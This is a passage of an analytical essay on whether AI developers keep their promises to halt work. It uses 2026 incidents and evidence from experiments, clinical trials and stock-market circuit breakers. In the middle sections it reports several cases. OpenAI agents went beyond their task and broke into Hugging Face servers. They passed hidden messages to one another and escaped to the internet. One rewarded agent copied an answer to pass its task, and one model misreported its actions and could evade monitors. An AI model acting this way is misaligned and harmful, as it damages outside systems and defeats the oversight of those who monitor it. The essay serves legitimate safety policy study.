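OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, and OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a group of testers. *Path to Astra* gives no figure below which the company would have held the model back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to sabotage a task. Monitoring was one of the safeguards for the release. OpenAI responds that Astra is less inclined to break the rules.

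OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but the update was late. On 18 August it said it would extend the framework to cover training as well as release, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI applied the existing definition of Critical to Astra. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview mentions a finished revision, so OpenAI seems to have released its first Critical model while it was still rewriting the rules for such models.

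### How much had other companies promised?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises were among the firmest in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was a clear policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI got the highest score on it, 50 percent, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less.

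The four leaders lost marks for different gaps:

- OpenAI would halt development at Critical but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.
- Anthropic would pause training and, as a last resort, withdraw a model, but its language about models already in use was weaker.
- Meta would stop only if its model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a similar model from a rival might excuse it.
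- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The scores measure documents, and a company could behave better or worse than its document. Grading also involves judgment, and giving Anthropic and xAI the same mark might seem harsh. Still, the survey shows that companies had promised little that they could later abandon. Anthropic's score reflects the policy it had before February 2026, so one of the four best promises is no longer in place.

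Stelling and colleagues also found that two companies loosened their frameworks in 2025 without explaining why. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and stopped promising that outsiders would test its safeguards. Google DeepMind began to allow decisions based on how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from models competitors have already released. Anthropic, by contrast, published long explanations of version 3.0, so outsiders can at least dispute its reasons.

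### Time inconsistency, learning or competition?

If Anthropic's promise was time-inconsistent, the company would have gained from it early and wanted to escape it as the time to honor it approached. It did gain early, as eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks and legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on them. In Version 3.0, Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped those it would have had to pause for, much as the theory predicts. Most of what it added, such as reports and a list of goals, is far less of a burden than a halt. Karnofsky wanted to make the change early partly because he thought the last possible moment might come fairly soon.

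He says that the revision was mainly about learning from design flaws. Some of what he describes was new, since nobody could have known in 2023 that a year of tests and a large trial would leave the risk from biological weapons unresolved, or how the thresholds would affect the people assessing them. Learning should also make some rules stricter, and the Risk Reports do subject internal models to more scrutiny. But he adds that the poor prospects for regulation had been apparent for some time, and that he doesn't think unilateral commitments were ever a good idea. A company can discover that an old promise was a mistake, but anyone who made a time-inconsistent promise could sincerely say the same when the time came to keep it.

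Anthropic's official reason was competition. This explains why the new policy delays the strictest safeguards until other companies adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead. It explains the timing less well, because rivals had not matched the promise in 2024 or 2025 either, and the exception in version 2 already covered that case. Anthropic could have waited and used the exception. Karnofsky objects that doing so would have taught other companies that they could scrap promises of this kind as soon as keeping them became inconvenient, without alarming anyone. That may be true, but using the exception would also have forced Anthropic to say publicly that a particular model had crossed a line.

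Competition doesn't explain OpenAI's conduct well. OpenAI didn't cite its clause about rivals in August or September, and it slowed down first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this something of a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Anthropic replied that its commitment to safe scaling hadn't changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI was seeing. However, OpenAI's delay lasted weeks, and the company might not be willing to delay for a year. The Hugging Face break-in had also given it its own reasons to tighten security.

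Comparing the two companies doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI partly kept a promise that delayed it by several weeks, and Anthropic dropped one that might have delayed it by years. That fits time inconsistency, if companies keep promises only when the delay is short, but it also fits learning, if they sensibly give up halts that aren't worth the delay. Anthropic also found out how hard the higher safeguards were by getting close to needing them, so it learned this just as the burden of keeping its promise became immediate.

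To tell the two apart, we would need a record of how difficult the people who made the promise expected it to be to keep. Karnofsky provides part of one. He was not at Anthropic in 2023, but he was helping to design policies of this kind, and he already thought that protecting models from theft by states would be unachievable if powerful AI came very soon. He supported asking for that protection anyway, expecting companies to object to whatever they couldn't do and hoping that people would eventually "figure something out". So at least one of the idea's designers had foreseen the difficulty that later counted against it. He says he didn't foresee that people would treat the promise as binding.

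## What have AI companies done when an emergency came?

The case for precommitment starts from the claim that people deciding during an emergency will lean towards continuing. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted something, mostly without a rule that required it. But OpenAI's staff had let agents continue after earlier warnings, and outsiders know this mainly because those agents later attacked another company.

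The main halts were these:

| What happened | When the company noticed | What it halted | When work resumed | What produced the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | The evaluation and the main model involved, some other training for two weeks, and the largest planned run | In stages, with the largest run on 28 August | Judgment at the time |
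| An OpenAI research model reached the internet, 20 September | Within 15 minutes | The run, then training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 1 October | Judgment, after an automatic stop failed |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in safety tests | Before release | The October release, shelved on 28 September | No release, but further training of the underlying model | Judgment against an internal standard |
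| No incident | – | The first stage of training Anthropic's next model, in a delay announced on 30 November | January at the earliest | Judgment at the time |

### The warnings before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that were stuck went looking for answers elsewhere. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as OpenAI described in a technical report in August.

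OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a service meant only to supply software. By 26 May, some had used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time, but OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who dealt with a later alarm didn't know about the messages or grasp their importance.

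On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

A week later the agents overloaded the service and it failed. On 5 July staff found that someone had gained administrator access to it, so they took it offline, fixed the flaw they knew about and built a replacement. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were on the internet again.

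The decision of 27 June comes closest in this history to what advocates of precommitment predict, because the staff had evidence of misbehaviour and let the run continue. But the usual pressures do not easily explain it. Pausing an evaluation for a few days would have disappointed no customers, wasted little money and given no rival a lead. The staff may simply have thought the activity was a nuisance. OpenAI was still reviewing how people had handled the early signs when it published its report, so the staff's reasons remain unclear.

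A fixed trigger could have helped even if nobody was reluctant to stop. With a rule to halt any run whose agents got around the limits on their network access, the on-call staff wouldn't have had to judge how serious this case was. The rule would still have depended on people passing on what they saw, which they didn't do properly in May.

Letting the agents continue may also have done harm that nobody could see at the time. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that was in training while the original board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken tools. In one case an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for success. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have contributed to the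 model's later behaviour. A halt in May might therefore have prevented some of the model's bad habits as well as the damage they caused.

### Slow detection and unwillingness to stop

Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face contained the intrusion, told law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Its alarm about the agents came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

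A promise to halt could not have shortened those six days, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to halt, but better monitoring might have. OpenAI had software that read the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is a rather generous test, since OpenAI improved the software with the incident in mind. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* asks California to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

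The delay on 19 July was different because OpenAI had an alert while its agents were still active. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and gained control of part of its cloud infrastructure. Nothing in OpenAI's chronology suggests that anyone argued for letting the runs continue. It was a Sunday, and staff were working out what the alert meant.

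A rule for handling uncertain alerts could have stopped the runs several hours earlier. By 18 August, OpenAI had introduced one for its most severe monitoring alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert of 19 July had fallen under such a rule and reached someone immediately, the runs should have stopped at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule would be as useful to people who want to stop but aren't sure they should as to people looking for an excuse to continue.

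The rule didn't guarantee a quick halt, though. The September run went on for about two and a half hours after its automatic shutdown failed. If the alert about it was in the most severe category, staff should have stopped the run by hand much sooner. OpenAI evidently hadn't had enough practice at following the rule when the software broke down.

OpenAI acted decisively once it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which it did on 20 July. That day it blocked ExploitGym from running and shut down a computing service used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. Two days later, OpenAI said it had stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, staff found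 another saved version and shut it down.

OpenAI wanted to stop, but it needed nine days to find everything it had to stop. It has since been building tools to identify and halt evaluations across the company. Without such tools, a binding commitment would have put OpenAI in breach for those nine days but wouldn't have helped it find the last copy any sooner.

### What kept running

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining work case by case. The two-week pause it announced in August was narrower. It covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and only for the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training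 for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

The cost is hard to judge from outside. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That excludes the delay to new models, which probably cost much more.

OpenAI also treated the two models in the attack differently. It locked away the internal research model that led the attack, but it had never planned to release that model. It kept GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, available. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards it has in public use and found that it tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time.

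OpenAI had a reason to keep selling the model. When the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That may well justify the decision, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have withdrawn a popular model if the safeguards had looked weaker. None of the halts in the table took away a product people were already paying for, so they are poor evidence of what a company would do in an emergency that called for withdrawing one.

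The September pause was wider, because it also stopped OpenAI from using its most capable models internally. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI probably paused on the day the model escaped, 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which would mean that OpenAI waited 18 days, but other accounts give the later date.

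Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access during frontier training and resumed work on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or easy to notice.

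OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Nobody outside the company had to approve it. The day before the announcement, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that they hadn't verified this.

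### Halts before any harm

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it, because its own tests found that the model was worse than its predecessor at reporting honestly what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). So OpenAI had some standard in mind, but applying it still required judgment.

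This is probably the best evidence that a company will stop without being forced to. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product in October, but gave up that launch on the eve of its annual developer conference. Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day.

Even so, several circumstances made OpenAI's decision easier. It had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship model to sell. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company would keep the underlying model and train it further, so most of the investment survived. A Senate subcommittee was also about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing models without outside safety checks. Under that scrutiny, releasing a model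 that misreported its own actions could have hurt OpenAI's business.

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations from 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and also paused some training environments for several weeks. The halts followed incidents in which Anthropic's own models had broken into real systems during testing. Both Anthropic and Meta disclosed such incidents after the attack.

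The November delay had no such cause. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and make their behaviour more reliable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens already moved, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic also held back some finished models, while the rest of its business went on. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* says that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards, and limited internal use of another while testing continued. But it had announced two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, three weeks before it made the training delay public.

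Anthropic's training delay shows at least that the company will accept a delay when the danger is still hypothetical. This is consistent with the view of precommitment advocates that people decide best before an emergency.

### Two readings of the same events

The events of 2026 can be read as refuting the strongest version of the case for precommitment, which holds that companies under pressure never stop. OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily, competed closely and were both preparing to sell shares to the public, yet they stopped work that mattered to them. OpenAI halted without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Competition evidently doesn't make a halt of a few weeks impossible.

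The other reading is that these halts fit a tendency to continue. They were partial and mostly short, the largest came after harm had occurred, and each company decided when its own halt would end. This allows for a weaker claim, that companies do stop, but later or for less time than they should.

Whether the problem returns after work resumes is a better test of a halt than its length. If two weeks are enough to fix the problem, a third only adds delay. In July, agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. In September, a research model escaped 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under new security rules. These were different systems, and the escaped model may not have been part of any work that OpenAI had paused. But both cases suggest that the company overestimated how well it had isolated its agents.

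The summer pause did make OpenAI's monitoring much better, but its isolation still wasn't good enough. In May and June, warnings about the agents went unreported or failed to stop them for weeks, whereas in September the alert came promptly. We can't tell whether OpenAI restarted out of impatience or because it believed the fixes would work. A rule that said only when to stop would not have prevented either premature restart, because OpenAI had already stopped both times.

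The attack on Hugging Face was also public by the time OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face had told the police, and its investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI could expect exposure whatever it did next, and continuing would have looked reckless. In June, when no outsider knew about the agents, staff let the run continue. Publicity may not explain the difference, because the evidence of danger was also much weaker in June. Still, a company's response to a public emergency may not show how it would respond to one that outsiders didn't know about.

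OpenAI had said that it would respond to an unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping" development, and it later wrote that the summer pause "put this commitment into action". But OpenAI decided which risks were unacceptable, so it could have paused nothing and still claimed to have kept its word. The pause is therefore better evidence about discretion than about precommitment. The stricter limits on GPT-6 Astra in August are a partial exception, because the Critical threshold in OpenAI's published framework contributed to them.

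### The decisions nobody publishes

Companies have good reason to announce a halt, especially after a public incident, because it shows that they take safety seriously. They have much less reason to announce that they carried on after an alarm. Outsiders who count the cases they hear about will probably overestimate how often companies stop.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a company faces 100 alarms, stops for 10 and continues through 90. It announces five of the halts, and one of the decisions to continue ends in a public disaster. Outsiders see the company halt in five of six cases, so they conclude that it stops 83 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent. Most of the 90 decisions to continue may have been right, if the alarms were false, but outsiders can't check that either.

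Some halts also go unreported, which creates an error in the opposite direction by making halts look rarer than they are. Engineers can stop a faulty run without telling the public, and OpenAI's shutdown of its software service on 5 July became known only through the later investigation. But these unreported halts are probably not the expensive ones that the argument for precommitment is mostly about.

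The famous incidents are not the only ones. METR documented dozens across the major AI companies in a separate report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* describes agents that went beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites and found software developers' access keys on the Education Department's site. Little is public about whether anyone noticed such activity as it happened and chose to let it continue.

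Outside investigators haven't been free to fill this gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the signs that staff noticed in May, the decision of 27 June and the response on 19 July. We would learn most from these about whether people were unwilling to stop. What is known about them comes from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing details that embarrassed it.

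AI companies rarely publish a decision to continue, but Anthropic did in August. It concluded in a 186-page report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards described there. Anthropic may have been right, and outsiders can dispute its reasons because it published them. But a long report prepared for publication is weak evidence of how on-call staff would behave in an emergency, when they must decide quickly.

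METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the findings. To find out whether people lean towards continuing, researchers would also need records of alarms that did not lead to a halt. The log would have to include what staff knew when they decided, how much a halt would have cost and whether the danger later proved real. Researchers could then begin to estimate how often people continue despite real danger, and whether they do so more often when stopping is expensive.

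## Do limits set in advance make people stop?

Better records of alarms would show how often people carry on after one, but not whether a rule written beforehand would have stopped them. Researchers have tested such limits in auctions, business exercises and artificial stock markets, and medicine and finance have relied on preset stopping points for decades. Limits that people set and enforce themselves have a mixed record, while those enforced by a machine or an outsider work better.

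### Limits that people set for themselves

Brockner, Shaw and Rubin (1979) studied people in an escalating conflict who had set limits beforehand, some publicly and some privately. Later researchers credit their work with showing that setting a limit can reduce escalation. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of getting people to leave a failing investment. One of the three most effective was setting a minimum target below which the decision-maker would change course. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one failed attempt to replicate the 1992 study, but it tested holding people accountable for their decisions, not setting targets.

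Experienced managers did less well with their own limits. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, senior executives in controlled experiments tended to stay committed to failing new products. Neither giving them better information nor asking them to choose a stopping rule at launch reduced this tendency much. The executives read the sales figures as more favourable than they were, and they found it hard to define an accurate rule for a complicated market. They were more likely to stop, and less likely to distort the figures, when a well-informed rule came from someone else.

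A rival makes self-imposed limits harder to keep. In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike had groups of four people bid for 10 Swiss francs. The highest bidder got the money, while the second-highest also paid their bid but got nothing. When students played, the bidding passed 10 francs in six of seven groups, and the winners lost 4.64 francs on average. When executives with at least seven years' experience played, it passed 10 francs in four of seven groups. In a later experiment, participants first thought about how the auction might unfold and set themselves a non-binding limit, but this did not reduce overbidding.

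Hafenbrädl and Woike think people break their limits because, when they set them calmly, they can't anticipate how much they will want to win. But a calm bidder might break the limit too. Suppose you planned to stop at 5 francs and a rival bids 5.25. If you drop out, you lose 5. If you bid 5.50, you gain 4.50 if the rival gives up, and lose 5.50 if the rival bids again and you then stop. The extra bid is worth making if there is more than a 5 percent chance that the rival will give up, and you will face much the same choice after the next bid. An AI developer that set itself a private limit on how far it would follow a rival could face the same kind of choice, with each further step looking small compared with what it would lose by dropping out.

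Experience helped more than limits did. When the students played a second time, only one of the seven groups passed 10 francs, although three of the seven executive groups still did. Telling new players what earlier groups had won or lost also reduced overbidding. So an AI company might benefit more from showing its managers detailed accounts of past failures than from asking them to write down when they would stop.

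### An automatic sale compared with a reminder

Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016), in *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, tested almost exactly the difference between an automatic halt and a discretionary one. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained value more readily than shares that have lost it. In the experiment, 72 participants could trade six assets over 30 rounds. In each round an asset's price rose by 6 percent or fell by 5 percent. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, between 40 and 60 percent, which the participants didn't know. An asset that had fallen a long way was therefore more likely to have a low chance of rising, so holding on to it was usually a mistake.

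One group traded without limits. A second group chose an upper and a lower price limit for each asset they bought, and the computer sold the asset when its price reached either limit. A third group chose limits in the same way, but the computer only alerted them when the price reached one, and they decided whether to sell.

People with automatic selling took 25 percent of their chances to sell at a loss, compared with 6 percent for people without limits and 5 percent for those who got reminders. All three groups took about 14 or 15 percent of their chances to sell at a gain. So the reminders did not make people sell more of their losing investments, even though they came at the moment people had planned to sell.

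The automatic sale constrained participants very little. They could change their limits in any round, or set them so far away that the price would never reach them. They could even buy an asset back at the same price immediately after the computer sold it, but they didn't. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that people foresaw their reluctance to accept a loss and used the automatic sale to overcome it. Inertia could also have contributed, because participants who did nothing after a reminder kept the asset, while those who did nothing after an automatic sale had already sold it. Either explanation favours stopping a training run automatically unless someone intervenes, rather than sending an alert and waiting for someone to act.

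The experiment was small, with 22 people in each group for the main comparison, and the reminder group took part in a separate session. Seven of the 22 people who could use automatic selling never set a limit. They too seemed less prone to the disposition effect than the group without limits. Automatic sales can't explain that difference, but with only seven people it may be chance.

An automatic order also carries out a bad plan as reliably as a good one. Fischbacher and colleagues cite evidence that British investors who used orders to sell at a loss had a smaller disposition effect, while Finnish investors who used orders to sell at a gain had a larger one. These investors chose their own orders, so the orders may not have caused the difference. Even so, an AI developer that automated the wrong trigger would reliably halt at the wrong times.

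### Planning to switch or planning to think

A developer could also write a rule that requires a review of an activity when an alarm sounds, without deciding the outcome in advance. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, compared the two kinds of rule as personal plans. They asked 183 people in Hamburg to choose a strategy for a general knowledge test and justify the choice in writing. Some then repeated to themselves that they would use only the best strategy. Others added a plan for disappointing feedback, either to switch strategy or to think about how things had been going.

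Everyone later read that they had done rather poorly in the first half of the test. By then they had finished the second half, in which the computer had shown some of them a clear improvement and others a decline. The percentages who switched were:

| | No plan | Goal only | Plan to switch | Plan to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a decline | 39 | 39 | 58 | 70 |
| After an improvement | 32 | 36 | 57 | 35 |

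People who had planned to switch did so at about the same rate whether their results were getting better or worse. Those who had planned to think mostly switched after a decline and mostly stayed after an improvement. A required review can therefore get people to stop while still letting them respond to new evidence. But in a second study, the plan to switch worked better under time pressure, and the plan to think did not. A simple rule to stop may therefore be better than a required review in an AI emergency with only minutes to act.

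Each cell of the table represents only 22 to 24 people, and the evidence that the plan to think had different effects after good and bad news fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). About four in ten of those who had told themselves to switch still stayed. Switching was also painless, since it took one click and people had reason to expect that they would go on with the same test. Selling a losing asset means accepting a loss, which may be why the reminder in the trading experiment did not help while a mental plan did here. For a developer, halting a valuable training run is more like selling a losing asset than like switching in this experiment.

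### Stopping too early

Limits can also make people stop when they should continue. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, proposed that people set mental budgets for different kinds of spending and track what they have spent. In his demonstrations, including a laboratory study with real money, people sometimes wrongly cut their investment because of what they had already spent, which is the reverse of the usual sunk-cost fallacy.

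In a hypothetical case, a developer budgets $1 billion for a training run and spends it all. Another $100 million would finish a safe model worth $500 million. If the managers treat the budget as a firm limit, they will stop for a reason unrelated to danger and forgo a net gain of $400 million. A limit on the computing power used in training could have the same fault if computing power turned out to be a poor guide to what a model can do.

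### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Medical trials can stop too early as well as too late. Suppose a trial compares a placebo with a drug that does nothing. If the researchers compare the groups once, at the end, a conventional test will wrongly find a difference 5 percent of the time. If they run the same test at five points during the trial and stop at the first positive result, they will be wrong about 14 percent of the time. An AI developer that tests a model every week with a fixed pass mark has the same problem, because each additional test is another chance of a false alarm.

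A stopping boundary corrects for this by demanding stronger evidence early on. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used version in 1979. It measures the difference between the groups in standard errors, where one standard error is roughly the difference that chance alone would typically produce. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k):

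| Share of the data collected | Difference needed to stop | How often chance alone would produce it at that look |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.56 standard errors | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 40% | 3.23 | About 1 in 800 |
| 60% | 2.63 | About 1 in 120 |
| 80% | 2.28 | About 1 in 44 |
| 100% | 2.04 | About 1 in 24 |

Over the whole trial, the chance of a false positive stays at 5 percent.

In most large trials, an independent committee sees the results as they come in, while the drug's manufacturer and the doctors treating the patients do not. The committee treats the boundary as strong guidance but can depart from it. It might continue past a boundary if the drug seemed to cause serious side effects that needed more study, or stop before reaching one if patients were dying. Many trials also require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

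The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows why doctors accept this arrangement. Extra heartbeats in heart-attack survivors are a sign of a higher risk of sudden death, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. CAST tested whether this saved lives. It included only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed, so by that measure the treatment was working for all of them.

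In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The difference is about 3.9 standard errors. Under the scheme above, that would be too small to stop the trial at the first look but more than enough at the second. CAST had its own boundaries, and the board also weighed how unlikely the drugs were to prove helpful.

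The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until 1991, when the researchers stopped that part too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not get it. Even an independent board with good data had first halted only the treatments that the evidence was clearly against. OpenAI's halts in 2026 were also partial, but the people who chose what to leave running had a stake in the decision.

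CAST also shows the risk of basing a stopping rule on the wrong measure. A rule based on extra heartbeats would have let the trial continue while patients died. AI capability tests are also indirect measures of danger, and their results could look reassuring while the actual danger grew.

Stopping is also easier to accept in medicine because a trial is meant to find out whether a treatment works, and an early stop for harm answers that question. A training run is meant to produce a model, so the people running it are more likely to see a halt as a failure.

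### Trading halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges need to be able to halt trading much faster than a committee can meet. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted a rule that halts all share trading when prices fall by a preset amount. Under the current rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13 percent. The market closes for the day if the index falls 20 percent.

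The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to the pandemic. Each time, the index reached the first threshold but not the second. Prices could still fall after a halt, and on 16 March the index closed down 12 percent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms judged that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members had helped run the system they were judging, but regulators also kept the rule and made it permanent in 2022.

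China's experience was much worse. From January 2016, a 5 percent move in its CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent and trading paused. Within about six minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7 percent and the market closed. On 7 January, the index hit both limits within half an hour of the opening, and the market closed only a couple of minutes after the pause ended. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

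Chinese officials said the rule had not been the main cause of the fall but had produced a "magnet effect", in which people set off a trigger by reacting to how close it is. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had published a model of this mechanism in 1994. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index is down 6 percent and a trader needs cash soon. If she sells now, she must accept a price 1 percent lower than she would like. If the market closes before she sells, she expects to lose another 3 percent by the time it reopens. She should sell now if she thinks the chance of a closure is above one in three. Her sale lowers prices a little further, which makes a closure more likely and gives the next trader more reason to sell.

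The difference in thresholds between the two countries probably mattered. After the first pause, Chinese traders were only two percentage points from a closure that would last until the next day, whereas American traders were six points from another 15-minute pause. Chinese share prices had also been very volatile, falling more than 5 percent on several days the previous summer. But investors, news and other trading rules differed too, so the effect of the thresholds can't be isolated by comparing two days in China with four in the United States.

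An AI halt could also have a magnet effect. A developer that expected a law to stop its next model at a capability threshold might hurry to release the model before the test, and customers who expected a service to stop might rush through as much work as possible. Staff who knew a halt was close could skip checks to finish a run. A short first pause would give less reason to rush than an indefinite one.

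### How much of this carries over to AI?

Trial boundaries and the American market rule depend on quantities that people can measure and agree on. Anyone can see that an index has fallen 7 percent, and doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died. Some AI triggers come close. If the monitoring works, it is clear whether an agent made an unauthorised connection to the internet. Capability thresholds are much less clear, as Anthropic found when months of tests failed to settle how much its models would help a novice build a weapon.

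Repeated use also lets people correct a rule. Researchers have run thousands of trials with stopping boundaries, and American exchanges have revised their thresholds several times since 1988. AI companies deal with many small alarms about individual runs, so they could learn how often a given trigger is wrong and how quickly staff respond. But a company will get few attempts at halting all of its most capable models, and a catastrophe could happen before it has corrected its first rule.

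Exchanges can use a trigger that halts trading without anyone judging whether the fall is justified, because a market can reopen after 15 minutes with little lost. A developer with a saved copy of a model can pause a training run almost as easily. Withdrawing a service that hospitals and businesses depend on would do more harm. Clinical trials are closer to that case because a stopped trial usually can't be restarted, so the decision to stop one relies on stronger evidence and a committee's judgment.

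In both institutions, the people who would lose most from stopping do not control the decision. A trader can't keep the exchange open, and a drug company's managers don't see the results that would tempt them to argue with the committee. But a trial's sponsor can usually overrule the committee, though it would have to explain itself to regulators and doctors, and China's regulator abandoned its own rule after four trading days. The regulator was probably right, because someone had to be able to revoke a bad rule, and the traders it stopped could not. At the AI companies, the executives who would lose from a halt have usually been able to decide whether the trigger has fired, when work can resume and whether to keep the rule at all.

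## Can a rule written today deal with a failure nobody has foreseen?

A halt rule for a clinical trial can be based on the number of deaths, but people who write one for AI have to guess which failures will matter in systems that nobody has built yet. If they guess wrong, the rule could stop harmless work for months, or staff could let a dangerous run continue because none of the failures listed in the rule has happened. This is the most serious objection to precommitment, because it could be right even if executives do lean towards continuing.

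### Why a list of triggers will be incomplete

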